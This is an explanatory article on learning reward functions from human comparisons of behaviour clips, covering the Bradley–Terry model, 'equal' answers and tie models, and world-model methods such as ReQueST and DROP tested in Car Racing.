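# Reward learning from one-shot human preferences with an option to express indifference

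## Background: learning a reward function from comparisons

Reward learning methods infer from human judgements what an artificial agent should aim for. In reinforcement learning, an agent gets a number called the reward after each step it takes in an environment, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. The rule that produces these numbers is the reward function. Programmers can write it by hand or have an algorithm fit it to people's answers about short clips of behaviour, usually about which of two clips is better. Some methods require a choice between the two clips, while others also accept the answer that they are equal.

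### Why ask people at all

The reward function for a game such as Go is easy to state because the rules define who has won, but most practical tasks have no such rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows how to write one that determines whether an egg is scrambled. One can write a rough approximation, but an agent that maximises it often does something nobody wanted.

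Researchers have written many reward functions for driving, and the results are not encouraging. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, tested published ones on two imaginary trips. In one, the car drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions whose totals they could calculate scored the crash higher. All nine failed a stricter test. Knox and colleagues calculated how rare crashes must be before each function favours driving over staying parked, and in no case was that crash rate lower than their estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine functions came from a racing video game, to which road-safety standards hardly apply. The estimate for drunk drivers is also rough, but the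 first test does not depend on it.

Comparisons can avoid this problem, because people can often recognise better behaviour without being able to put a number on it. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also trained on the true total reward of each clip to test whether scores would work better if people could supply them. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robots, but neither signal was consistently better on Atari video games.

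### Segments, comparisons and the reward model

A segment is a short sequence of states and actions, which record what the environment looked like and what the agent did at each step. A comparison is one question about one pair of segments, which the person sees as clips. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, clips lasted one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds on average to answer. The reward model is the function trained on the answers, here a neural network that takes a state and an action and returns a number. The answers are only about whole clips, so training has to infer the value of individual steps from them.

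Christiano and colleagues ran three processes in parallel. An agent learned to increase the reward predicted by the current reward model, a person compared pairs of segments of the agent's behaviour, and an optimiser refitted the reward model to all the answers so far. With 700 human comparisons per task, their agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward in a set of simulated robotics tasks. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task for which no reward function existed.

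The link between step values and verdicts is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. It still underlies the most common training objective for reward models, according to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). One adds up the predicted rewards $\hat r$ over each segment and takes the difference, the reward gap:

$$\Delta = \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1) - \sum_t \hat r(s_t^2, a_t^2)$$

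The predicted chance that the person prefers the first segment is a logistic function of that gap:

$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives the four steps of the first segment 1, 1, 0 and 1, and the four steps of the second 1, 0, 0 and 0. The sums are 3 and 1, so the gap is 2, and the chance that the rater picks the first segment is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers 0.88 to 0.84 and allows for mistakes even on obvious pairs.

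Each answer then becomes a preference label μ, which is 1 for "first" and 0 for "second". The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the predictions fit the labels, summed over all pairs:

$$L = -\sum \left[\, \mu \ln P(\text{first}) + (1-\mu) \ln P(\text{second}) \,\right]$$

For the pair above, the answer "first" adds −ln 0.88, about 0.13, to the loss, while "second" adds −ln 0.119, about 2.13. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total loss, which widens the reward gaps that agree with the human's answers and shrinks or reverses those that disagree. The loss depends only on the gap between the two segments' total rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every step has no effect when the segments are equally long.

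All this assumes that people judge a clip by the reward summed within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) dispute this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They compare a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall, which ends before the impact, with a clip of a car that escapes the wall with a scrape. Summed reward favours the speeding car because its crash lies outside the clip, but most people would presumably prefer the car that escaped. They propose that people respond instead to how far each action falls short of the best one available, and this model better predicted the human preferences they gathered in a grid-world task. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) warn in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that a poor model of how people form preferences risks producing a poor reward function.

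The dispute also affects what "equal" means. If each step has a reward of −1, two clips of the same length have the same total reward, even when one shows a vehicle heading straight for its goal and the other shows it driving away. A person would be unlikely to call those clips equal.

### The possible answers

| Answer | Meaning | Preference label μ |
|---|---|---|
| First | The first segment is better | 1 |
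| Second | The second segment is better | 0 |
| Equal | Neither segment is better | 0.5 |
| Skip | The person declines to judge | None: the pair stays out of training |

A forced choice has "first" and "second" as its only substantive answers, sometimes with a skip button beside them.

Christiano and colleagues let raters prefer either segment, call the pair a "tie", or answer "can't tell". A tie split the label evenly between the two segments, which pushes their predicted reward sums towards each other. A "can't tell" kept the pair out of the database. They asked raters to choose "tie" for clips that looked about the same, and "can't tell" for clips they did not understand or found hard to evaluate. In the pendulum task, where the aim is to keep a pole upright, they told raters to expect many ties when the pole had fallen, and many "can't tells" when it was off the side of the screen.

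The human audit of language-model answers in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) defines a tie more narrowly. There, "tie" means equally good, and a single button covers "both bad" and "cannot judge". Two equally bad answers are therefore grouped with pairs the rater could not judge, whereas two fallen pendulums would have counted as a tie under the convention above. Anyone comparing tie rates across datasets has to check which convention the raters followed.

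Christiano and colleagues write in a footnote about their simulated rater that the reward model still learns a good deal from ties, provided that ties do not make up too much of the data. They did not test this. They tried six modifications of their method to see which parts mattered, but none removed the tie button.

Standard preference models give "no preference" a probability of zero, as Knox and colleagues note, because the probabilities of "first" and "second" already add up to one. The "equal" answer therefore labels an outcome that the model rules out.

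### Sparse labels

People can also give sparse labels, which assign a category to a single step instead of comparing two clips. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) designed a method in which a user labels steps as good, neutral or unsafe, and each category has a fixed reward. They tested it with simulated users in environments including the video game Car Racing.

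Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, used the same three categories in that game with a real person. Reaching a new track tile is good and earns 10. Staying on tiles the car has already visited is neutral and earns 0. Driving on the grass or the kerb is unsafe and earns −1. The reward model is a classifier that estimates the probability of each category, and the reward of a step is the average of the three constants, weighted by these probabilities. For example, a step with probabilities of 70% good, 20% neutral and 10% unsafe gets 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 − 0.1 × 1 = 6.9.

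Such labels locate the good or bad moment exactly, which a judgement of a whole clip does not. But someone has to choose the constants, and this brings back part of the hand-written reward function. With 10 and −1, one new tile offsets ten steps on the grass, and more labelling will not correct that trade-off if the user disagrees with it.

A "neutral" label fixes the reward of a single step at 0, whereas an "equal" answer applies to a pair of clips and doesn't show whether both are excellent or both are terrible.

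### What "one-shot" means

Kazantzidis and colleagues call their forced-choice method DROP, for "Dream-world Reward learning from One-shot Preferences", and the version with an equal answer DROPe. (The dream world is a simulator learned from recorded experience.) The name is easy to misread, since "one-shot" could mean at least three things:

- someone collects the clips in one go, and not in rounds that depend on what the reward model has learned so far;
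- a person judges each pair only once;
- all the feedback is in before training starts.

Kazantzidis and colleagues use "one-shot" to describe how the clips are collected. A user plays in the simulator for a few minutes, and all the pairs come from that play. The earlier conference version by Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, uses the term the same way. Their method also fits the other two descriptions, because the reward model trains only once the answers are in, and each pair normally gets one answer, with a second labeller serving as a check on consistency.

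Gathering all the feedback before training is known to be risky. When Christiano and colleagues took comparisons only from the beginning of training, the agent's behaviour later moved away from what the clips had shown, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced extremely long rallies. The researchers concluded that people should generally give feedback throughout training. A user who deliberately drives both well and badly may cover more situations than an untrained agent does, but this has to be shown for each task.

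### Why a single judgement matters

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person forced to choose between two clips with equal reward picks the first half the time. If the first clip's reward is higher by 2, they pick it 88% of the time. A single "first" barely separates the two cases, since it is only about 1.8 times as likely under the larger gap. Repeating the question would help a great deal because several answers can split between the clips, while one answer cannot. With ten independent answers, a five–five split is about 77 times as likely under a gap of 0 as under a gap of 2.

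Preference datasets that keep several annotators' labels for the same pair are also scarce, according to *Whose Gold?* (2026). In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of language-model responses, weak preferences were less stable than strong ones. Ten participants repeated their judgements after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side again in 73.9% of the cases they had first called "much better", but in only 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better". (The scale also offered "about the same", so the rate expected from guessing is not quite 50%.) A forced choice would have recorded both kinds of preference identically.

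A single binary choice gives the direction of a preference but not its strength, as Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) note in *Preference Learning with Response Time*. A reward model learns from many choices at once, however, and *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary methods recover strength by generalising between comparisons. If a dataset holds many similar pairs that are all nearly equal, the forced choices will go both ways, and the fitted reward gap will be small. A forced choice always hides near-equality in the individual pair. The dataset as a whole can still reveal it if there are enough similar pairs, but a few hundred comparisons may not include many.

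Another remedy is to replace the choice with a slider, as in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), so that users can show how much they prefer one robot trajectory to another. One can also time the answers, since people tend to decide more slowly between options they like about equally. However, the analyses in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) suggest that response times add little when the preference is weak, which is when an "equal" answer would apply.

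An equal button lets the person report directly that they see no difference between two options. How much this adds over the alternatives is an empirical question. With a forced choice, the person labels a near-equal pair "first" or "second" more or less at random. A skip discards the pair, and sparse labels don't require the person to compare anything.

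## Collecting comparisons inside a learned simulator

Some of the clips that people compare have to show bad behaviour. If a reward model is trained only on clips of good driving, its training data contain no evidence that driving on grass is worse than staying on the road. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent produces the bad clips by making mistakes, which does no harm in a video game but would on a public road.

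A world model avoids this problem. It is a simulator, learned by neural networks from recorded experience, that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A simulated car can leave the road repeatedly without damaging anything. The networks infer the laws of motion from the recordings, and the reward model is learned from people's answers, so nobody has to write either by hand. Only the recordings have to come from the real environment. As Reddy and colleagues point out, the same world model can be used with any number of reward functions, so the cost and risk of recording need to be incurred only once.

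### Earlier methods

Reddy and colleagues called their method ReQueST, for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". They let an agent act at random, trained a world model on the recordings, and then had a computer compose clips from scratch. The computer adjusts a clip's states and actions step by step until the clip scores highly on one of four targets:

- uncertainty, meaning that several reward models disagree about the clip;
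- high predicted reward, which exposes behaviour that the reward model overrates;
- low predicted reward, which brings up unsafe behaviour;
- novelty, meaning distance from the clips already labelled.

The user gives a sparse label to every step of the four clips, the computer retrains the reward models, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied.

Heavily optimised clips can look unrealistic, so Reddy and colleagues maximised J(τ) + λ log p(τ), where J is one of the four targets, p(τ) is the probability of the clip τ under the world model, and λ is the weight on realism. In Car Racing, the clips were incomprehensible even with a large λ, and the best results came from clips that strictly followed the world model's predictions.

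In a simple navigation task, the resulting reward model recognised every unsafe state, although the agent had never visited one. Agents trained on clips from the ordinary training environment failed 75% of the time. The test favoured ReQueST by design, because the trap lay in a corner that the agent rarely reached in training, while ReQueST could place the agent anywhere on the map. When Reddy and colleagues tested the agent under the training conditions, ReQueST did no better than the other methods. But it outperformed them in Car Racing, where the training and test conditions were also the same.

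In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues repeated the exercise with real people instead of simulated users. Their agent collects apples in a three-dimensional world where it can fall off a cliff. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the world to supply recordings. Contractors gave feedback as "reward sketches", curves drawn with the mouse to rate every moment of a clip. One contractor sketched 500 clips of random behaviour, and a further 200 sketches covered clips optimised by the computer for high or low predicted reward. Sketching took ten hours in all.

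The agent ate two of the three apples on average, and its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than a standard agent's. All of those falls were mistakes contractors made while recording. The standard agent ate all three apples but fell more than 900 times even in the best case.

Rahtz and colleagues also tried the good, neutral and unsafe labels, but the agent then barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the labels included almost no examples of success. A person steering inside the simulator could have produced such clips on demand. The researchers did steer in it by keyboard, but mainly to test their models, for instance by walking backwards off the cliff. They also briefly tried steering to make clips for a test set, but gave up because it took too long across six versions of the environment.

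*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) introduced comparisons to this setting. Its method, MoP-RL, takes clips from the agent's planning. To choose an action, the planner simulates many random action sequences in the world model, scores them with the current reward model, keeps the best and draws the next batch close to those. After several rounds, the sequences converge on behaviour that the current reward model scores highly. MoP-RL uses the simulated sequences from all these rounds as clips, so it needs no further simulation to produce them. It then picks the pairs with the highest information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward function after an answer.

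MoP-RL largely avoids near-equal pairs. Liu and colleagues drew clips from every round because those from the last round alone might be too similar for people to compare reliably. Their simulated labeller skipped any pair whose true rewards differed by less than a threshold, to mimic the trouble people have comparing such pairs. It never answered "equal" or made a mistake.

In a simple maze with 60 comparisons, MoP-RL reached full success after 30 training runs, against 200 for PEBBLE, a leading method without a world model. But MoP-RL's world model had already used 1,000 recorded trajectories, while PEBBLE's initial exploration used 150. MoP-RL therefore needed more experience in total for a single user, and would need less only if several users shared the world model. When the agent saw the same maze as images instead of coordinates, MoP-RL did better, with 2,800 runs against at least 5,300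 and a success rate of 25% against zero. MoP-RL's agent also acts in the real environment while its reward model is still being trained, so the method does not remove the danger of early mistakes.

### DROP step by step

In both ReQueST and MoP-RL, a person repeatedly waits for clips and then judges them. To avoid this waiting, Kazantzidis and colleagues let the person drive. Their pipeline has four steps, and the numbers below are for Car Racing, where the player sees a car and its track from above.

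They first train the world model on 600 recorded episodes of 1,000 steps each, which they had played by keyboard, mostly driving safely but sometimes making deliberate mistakes. An image encoder learns to compress each picture from 21,168 numbers to a code of 32. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, learns to predict the next code from the current code, the action and the memory. It needs the memory because a still picture does not show how fast the car is moving. The prediction is a probability distribution. The computer draws one code from it and uses that code as the next input. Training took about ten hours on one graphics processor.

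Next, a person drives in the simulator. A decoder turns each predicted code back into a picture, and the person responds with the arrow keys, as in the original game. They play ten episodes of about 30 seconds each, five minutes in total, and sometimes leave the road on purpose.

The computer then draws pairs of 20-step segments uniformly at random from this play, and the person judges them. Kazantzidis and colleagues considered other ways of sampling, but these brought no significant advantage in early trials. If an episode of 1,000 steps lasts 30 seconds, a segment covers about 0.6 seconds of driving, which gives two cars on the road little time to behave differently. The 500 pairs used to train the best preference-based reward models contain about 20,000 steps, twice as many as the play itself, so each step appears in two segments on average.

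The reward model is an ensemble of neural networks trained with the cross-entropy loss on the preference labels. Its input is the compressed code, the memory and the action, so it does not need to process images.

Finally, the car drives in the real environment (here, the original game). The computer encodes the current picture and simulates 15 candidate action sequences in the world model, each 15 steps long. It adds up the predicted reward along each sequence and picks the one with the highest total. The car carries out the first four actions, and the computer plans again from the new picture. This method is called model predictive control. The candidates are all sensible manoeuvres, such as braking, driving straight, or turning left for ten steps and then going straight for five, so some of the car's competence comes from this list rather than from people's answers.

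### The four variants

Kazantzidis and colleagues compared four variants, which differ in what they ask the person.

| Variant | What the person judges | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROS | One step | What happened at this step? | Good, neutral, unsafe, skip |
| DROP | A pair of segments | Which is better? | First, second, skip |
| DROPe | A pair of segments | Which is better, or are they equal? | First, second, equal, skip |
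| DROPJ | A pair of segments | Is the first safe? Is the second safe? If both are, which is better? | Yes or no for each, then first, second or equal; skip |

In DROPJ, a safe clip automatically beats an unsafe one, and two unsafe clips count as equal. The safety answers also determine how strong the preference label is.

The instructions for DROP told the person to skip every pair that they would have called equal in DROPe. DROP therefore discards near-equal pairs, and the person never has to choose between them arbitrarily. Any difference between DROP and DROPe reflects the value of keeping those pairs, and gives little evidence about the harm done by arbitrary choices.

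### One-shot against iterative collection

DROS and ReQueST both use sparse labels, so comparing them isolates the effect of where the clips come from. Kazantzidis and colleagues tested both with a real user and found that DROS achieved a higher return (the total reward in a test drive) at every number of labels they tried.

The statistical support is weak. A one-sided test comparing the best model of each method gave p = 0.0605, so a difference at least this large would occur about 6% of the time if the methods were equally good. A two-sided test, which does not assume in advance that DROS is better, would give roughly 0.12. The share of time spent on the grass did not differ between the methods. In the earlier conference paper, Kazantzidis and colleagues reported that every method differed significantly from ReQueST in return, but the p-value for DROS in the extended version does not support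 that at the usual 5% level.

Each model also had only ten test drives. These drives show how much the return varies from track to track, but not how much it would vary if another person had supplied the five minutes of play.

Kazantzidis and colleagues attribute DROS's higher return to its more varied clips. They slid a window along each clip and used a determinant to measure how different the states inside the window were. For two states written as vectors of length one, the determinant is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they are at right angles. The sum over all windows averaged 25.64 for DROS and 14.38 for ReQueST.

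This metric measures variety within a clip. A hundred copies of one eventful clip would score well. A clip of a stationary car would score close to zero, even though ReQueST may choose it because the earlier data contain few like it. A two-dimensional map of the states is better evidence of variety between clips. On the map, the DROS states spread broadly and the ReQueST states formed tighter clusters, although ReQueST also reached a few regions that the driver had missed.

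The saving in time is much clearer. ReQueST needed 3 minutes and 14 seconds of computation for each 50-step segment. That meant 145 minutes of waiting for the 45 segments used by its highest-return model, and 242 minutes for a model trained on 75 segments. The driver in DROS needed five minutes. A faster computer would narrow the gap, but Kazantzidis and colleagues expect harder environments to need more optimisation per segment, which would widen it. Both methods also require labelling, which took about an hour for the best DROS model.

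They did not run MoP-RL. They argue that its planning adds significant overhead of its own, but they give no timings. In this setting, nobody has compared random pairs from a person's play with pairs chosen for information gain. The evidence for one-shot collection therefore comes from sparse labels, while most variants that rely on it use comparisons.

ReQueST also regularly shows the user the behaviour that the reward model currently rates highest, so the user can catch a mistake before the agent acts on it. DROP collects its comparisons in one shot, so no later clip can reveal the reward model's mistakes. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest adding one or a few rounds of optimised clips after the one-shot stage. At ReQueST's speed, a round of four clips would take about 13 minutes to compute.

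### Where the simulator falls short

World models can produce artefacts that make clips hard to judge. In Rahtz and colleagues' clips, apples shimmered in and out of existence, and long sequences sometimes dissolved into a jumble of colours. The researchers told contractors to sketch a 0 whenever they could not tell what was happening, so training treated unreadable moments as neutral. An equal answer would have a similar effect if people used it for clips they could not judge. Kazantzidis and colleagues told users to skip such clips instead. When two people separately judged the same 600 pairs for DROPJ, both skipped 172 of them because of artefacts or ambiguity.

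The simulator also blurs the track tiles that separate a "good" step from a "neutral" one, so the labeller had to infer progress from the accelerator and from whether the scene was changing.

The method also depends on a competent driver, who has to cover the situations the car will meet and deliberately make the mistakes that the clips need to show. If the driver never takes a sharp bend too fast, no clip will show it. Kazantzidis and colleagues acknowledge this, and in the conference paper they give flying a helicopter as an example of a task for which skilled users and recordings would be hard to find.

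The recordings also need to cover some danger. Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend including past failures or staged ones, such as a vehicle gently touching a foam barrier. Their statement that training involves no unsafe states therefore doesn't cover what happened during recording. Rahtz and colleagues found that actual failures are not always necessary. They removed every unsafe recording, repeated the whole process with new sketches, and saw no significant change in safety. However, an agent in their environment can come close to the edge without falling, while a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor has no such intermediate stage.

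To see how good the simulator has to be, Kazantzidis and colleagues retrained it on 25 recorded episodes and on 10, instead of 600. Each time, they collected the same amount of new play and answers for DROPe and DROPJ. With 25 episodes, the simulator could barely recreate a bend, but the car still drove fairly well. DROPJ's performance fell very little, while DROPe's fell more. With 10 episodes, both failed, and the car could manage only trivial driving.

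The result at 25 episodes is encouraging for anyone with few recordings, but it comes from one simple game, and the version with obstacles generally needed more. The test also doesn't show what caused the failure at 10 episodes, because the same world model produces the clips and simulates the candidate manoeuvres. Either bad clips or bad planning could be responsible, though Kazantzidis and colleagues blame the planning.

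### Repairing the simulator with comparisons

DROP's world model stays fixed once people start judging clips, so more answers about good driving would not fix a faulty simulator and could even make matters worse. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze in which a faulty world model lets the agent pass through a wall. One clip reaches the goal in three steps by going through the wall, and another takes seven steps around it. Someone asked which clip does the task better may well choose the impossible one, and the reward model then learns to favour the error.

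Their remedy is to ask which clip is more physically realistic. They keep the Bradley–Terry model but replace the summed reward of a segment σ with its log-likelihood under the world model:

$$\ell(\sigma) = \sum_t \ln \hat T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $\hat T$ is the probability that the world model assigns to the next state. Training on the answers makes realistic transitions more probable in the simulator and impossible ones less probable.

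Learning a whole world model this way takes a very large number of comparisons. Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed about a million to reach an error comparable to that from 1,000 recorded transitions, although in one sliding-tile puzzle the comparisons gave a far lower error. At seven seconds each, roughly the time per comparison in the driving experiment, a million comparisons would take more than 1,900 hours.

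Repairing an existing world model takes less work. RENEW asks for comparisons where several copies of the model make different predictions. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons chosen this way raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, while spreading the comparisons evenly raised it to 93.2%. The advantage was smaller in 20-by-20 mazes, where the shares were 94.9% and 93.2%. In the puzzle game Sokoban, targeted comparisons improved the world model, while evenly spread ones made it worse.

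All these answers came from an error-free program with access to the true dynamics, and each clip was a single step in a small environment. People may well be good at spotting a car that passes through a wall, but Bhamidipaty and colleagues have not yet tested this. It is also unclear how much realism judgements would help with subtler faults, such as a car that grips slightly too well on a bend, and the researchers target only obvious violations.

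For DROP, this suggests a use for the clips that people now skip. Skipping a clip keeps an invented artefact out of the reward model's training data, but the fault remains in the simulator, and the planner may still encounter it. The planner has few chances to exploit such a fault because it chooses from only 15 ordinary manoeuvres. A more powerful planner would search more widely and have more chances to do so.

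## How an equal answer enters the training objective

The simplest way to handle an "equal" answer is to discard the pair. Researchers have also kept the pair in the cross-entropy loss with a preference label of 0.5, added a separate penalty on any difference in predicted reward, or replaced the Bradley–Terry model with one in which a tie is a third outcome. These three methods all push the predicted reward gap towards zero, but they differ in how strongly they do so and in what they assume about the person who answered.

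### Dropping the pair

DROP discards near-equal pairs, as do many developers of language models. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3, whose developers collected four grades of preference, from "significantly better" to "marginally better", but trained on the top two as if they were the same and discarded the rest. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) quotes the statisticians Rao and Kupper, who objected in 1967 that a model without ties does not make full use of the "no preference" answers.

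A tied pair is uninformative only if the model already predicts equality. If the model predicts a large gap, the tie shows that the prediction is wrong. Bhamidipaty and colleagues nevertheless leave tied pairs out when they repair world models, arguing that such pairs add an uninformative training signal. They also tried giving ties a label of 0.5, which made little difference, and not always in the same direction.

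If a tied pair is dropped from training, its predicted reward gap depends only on what the network learns from other pairs. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, reports that the standard Bradley–Terry model often gives tied pairs sizeable gaps. This is unsurprising if the loss covers only strict preferences, because such a loss does not penalize a gap on a tied pair.

### A preference label of 0.5

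Let p be the predicted chance of "first", so that one pair adds L = −μ ln p − (1 − μ) ln(1 − p) to the cross-entropy loss. Because p is a logistic function of the reward gap Δ, widening the gap raises ln p at a rate of 1 − p and lowers ln(1 − p) at a rate of p. The derivative of the loss is therefore

$$\frac{dL}{d\Delta} = -\mu(1-p) + (1-\mu)\,p = p - \mu$$

Training moves the gap in the direction opposite to this derivative, and the derivative's size determines how strongly the pair affects the gap. For an equal answer, the derivative is p − 0.5. If the model predicts a gap of 0, then p is 0.5 and the derivative is 0, so the answer has no effect. If the model predicts a gap of 2, then p is 0.88 and the derivative is 0.38, so training reduces the gap. As the predicted gap widens, the size of the derivative levels off at 0.5. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) derives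 the same expression for language models in the form ½ tanh(Δ/2).

A "first" answer at a gap of 2 pulls the gap up by only 0.12, because the model already assigned that answer a high probability. One equal answer therefore offsets about three "first" answers on the same pair.

An equal answer has no effect while the gap in predicted reward is zero, but if other answers push the gap away from zero, the equal answer pulls it back. A new network usually predicts similar rewards for everything, so equal answers have little effect until strict preferences have opened some gaps. A dataset of only equal answers would be useless, since a reward function that gives every step the same number fits it perfectly.

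The effect of a tie on the reward model depends on how the two clips differ. Suppose a person calls a clean left-hand bend and a clean right-hand bend equal, but the model gives the left one a higher reward. Training on that answer reduces the weight on whatever distinguishes left from right. Moya and colleagues use this effect deliberately by pairing responses of equal quality that differ in an irrelevant feature, such as length. They show that each tie changes the model only along that difference. Since a tie has no effect when the model already scores both responses equally, they select the ties for which it predicts the largest reward gaps.

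### How the 0.5 label relates to a forced choice

Suppose a person sees no difference between two clips, has no "equal" button to press, and picks one at random. If the model predicts a reward gap of 2 between them, the answer pulls the gap either up by 0.12 or down by 0.88. On average the pull is 0.38 down, the same as from a 0.5 label. With enough data, random choices and 0.5 labels would train the same reward model.

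The randomness of forced choices matters when there is little data. If two options are equally good and the model correctly predicts a gap of 0, a forced choice still produces a gradient of magnitude 0.5 in an arbitrary direction, whereas a label of 0.5 produces none. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove more generally that finer labels reduce the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of models can fit random noise.

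*EditReward* (2025), which presents a reward model for image editing, includes each tied pair twice in the training data, once with each image as the winner. The reasoning is that two images can be equally good overall but have different strengths, and that opposite labels teach the model about these trade-offs. But if the loss depends only on one overall reward, the two entries add up to twice the loss of a 0.5 label, so the model learns nothing extra about the trade-offs.

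The proof by Liu, Pan and colleagues depends on one condition, that the labels for a pair on average equal the true probability that the first option is better. If 80% of people would prefer the first option when forced to choose, then labels that are 60% "first" and 40% "equal" satisfy the condition, because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Whether people use an equal button in these proportions is an empirical question, and both tie models described below imply that they do not.

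### Can Bradley–Terry handle equal answers?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) write in *Multi-Type Preference Learning* that a significant limitation of the Bradley–Terry model is its "inability to handle cases of equal preference". This is true of the model's probabilities. It assigns none to ties, so it cannot predict how often, or for which pairs, people will answer "equal".

Labelling an equal answer 0.5 trains the reward model towards giving both items in the pair the same reward. The loss on the pair has a single minimum of ln 2, about 0.69, where the reward gap is 0. At a gap of 2, the loss is 1.13. The loss never reaches zero because the model assigns probability only to strict answers, but this does not prevent training towards equality. Christiano and colleagues trained on ties this way in 2017, and DROPe does too.

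Liu, Xu and colleagues propose a separate loss for tied pairs, the squared difference between the two predicted rewards:

$$L_{\text{equal}} = \text{average of } \Delta^2 \text{ over the tied pairs}$$

They multiply the squared gap between a tied pair's predicted rewards by a weight, usually 0.05, and add it to the cross-entropy loss on the strict preferences. This does not give ties a probability either, so the limitation they identify remains. It does change how strongly a tie pulls the two predictions together. If the predicted rewards are sums over the segments, the pull at a gap of Δ is 2 × 0.05 × Δ. At a gap of 2 this is 0.2, about half the pull of a 0.5 label. But the penalty's pull keeps growing with the gap, while the label's never exceeds 0.5. The penalty overtakes the label at a gap of about 5, and at a gap of 20 its pull is 2, four times the label's maximum. It therefore corrects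 the model's largest errors more strongly, but an accidental press of the equal button also does more harm.

The weight also has to be chosen carefully. At a weight of 1, the pull at a gap of 2 would be 4, more than ten times that of a 0.5 label, and Liu, Xu and colleagues found that performance declined slightly at this weight.

Their formula also averages the two kinds of answer separately, which changes how much each strict preference counts. Suppose 380 of 400 answers are ties. Each strict preference would have a weight of 1/400 in a single average over all the pairs, but has a weight of 1/20 in the separate average over the 20 strict preferences. Some of the method's benefit could therefore come from giving strict preferences more weight rather than from the squared penalty.

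### A tie as an outcome of its own

Rao and Kupper's model starts from the limits of perception. A person perceives the reward gap with some random error, which follows a logistic distribution. If the perceived gap is above a threshold δ, they answer "first". If it is below −δ, they answer "second", and anywhere in between they answer "equal". With ν = exp(δ), the probabilities are

$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{1}{1 + \nu e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad P(\text{second}) = \frac{1}{1 + \nu e^{\Delta}}$$

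$$P(\text{equal}) = (\nu^2 - 1)\, P(\text{first})\, P(\text{second})$$

With δ = 0, ν is 1, ties disappear and the Bradley–Terry model returns.

Robotics researchers use the same model under another description. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, added an "About Equal" option to the comparisons from which a robot learns. They built on a 1977 paper on thresholds of indifference and defined

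$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\delta - \Delta)}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = (\exp(2\delta) - 1)\, P(\text{first})\, P(\text{second})$$

Substituting ν = exp(δ) gives Rao and Kupper's formulas exactly, because exp(δ − Δ) = exp(δ) × exp(−Δ) and exp(2δ) = exp(δ)².

Bıyık and colleagues set δ to 1 in their simulations. At a gap of 0, "first" and "second" each have probability 0.27, and "equal" has 0.46. At a gap of 2, "first" has 0.73, "second" 0.05 and "equal" 0.22. The simulated people perceive the gap with error, so the threshold is far from a sharp cutoff. They choose a side more than half the time when the clips are exactly equal, and they still call more than a fifth of pairs equal when the gap is twice the threshold.

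The training loss for an equal answer is −ln P(equal). Its derivative with respect to the gap between the two rewards is P(first) − P(second). At a gap of 2, this is 0.73 − 0.05 = 0.68, so training on an equal answer reduces the gap.

Davidson published a different model in 1970. As Chen and colleagues explain, it starts from the choice axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce, which here requires the odds of "first" against "second" to equal exp(Δ), just as they do without an equal button. Davidson added that the probability of a tie should be proportional to the geometric mean of the other two probabilities (the square root of their product). The result is

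$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{e^{\Delta/2}}{D}, \qquad P(\text{second}) = \frac{e^{-\Delta/2}}{D}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = \frac{2\nu_D}{D}$$

where D = exp(Δ/2) + exp(−Δ/2) + 2ν_D makes the three add up to one. The parameter ν_D sets how common ties are. (Some papers write ν_D in place of 2ν_D, so values from different papers may not be comparable.)

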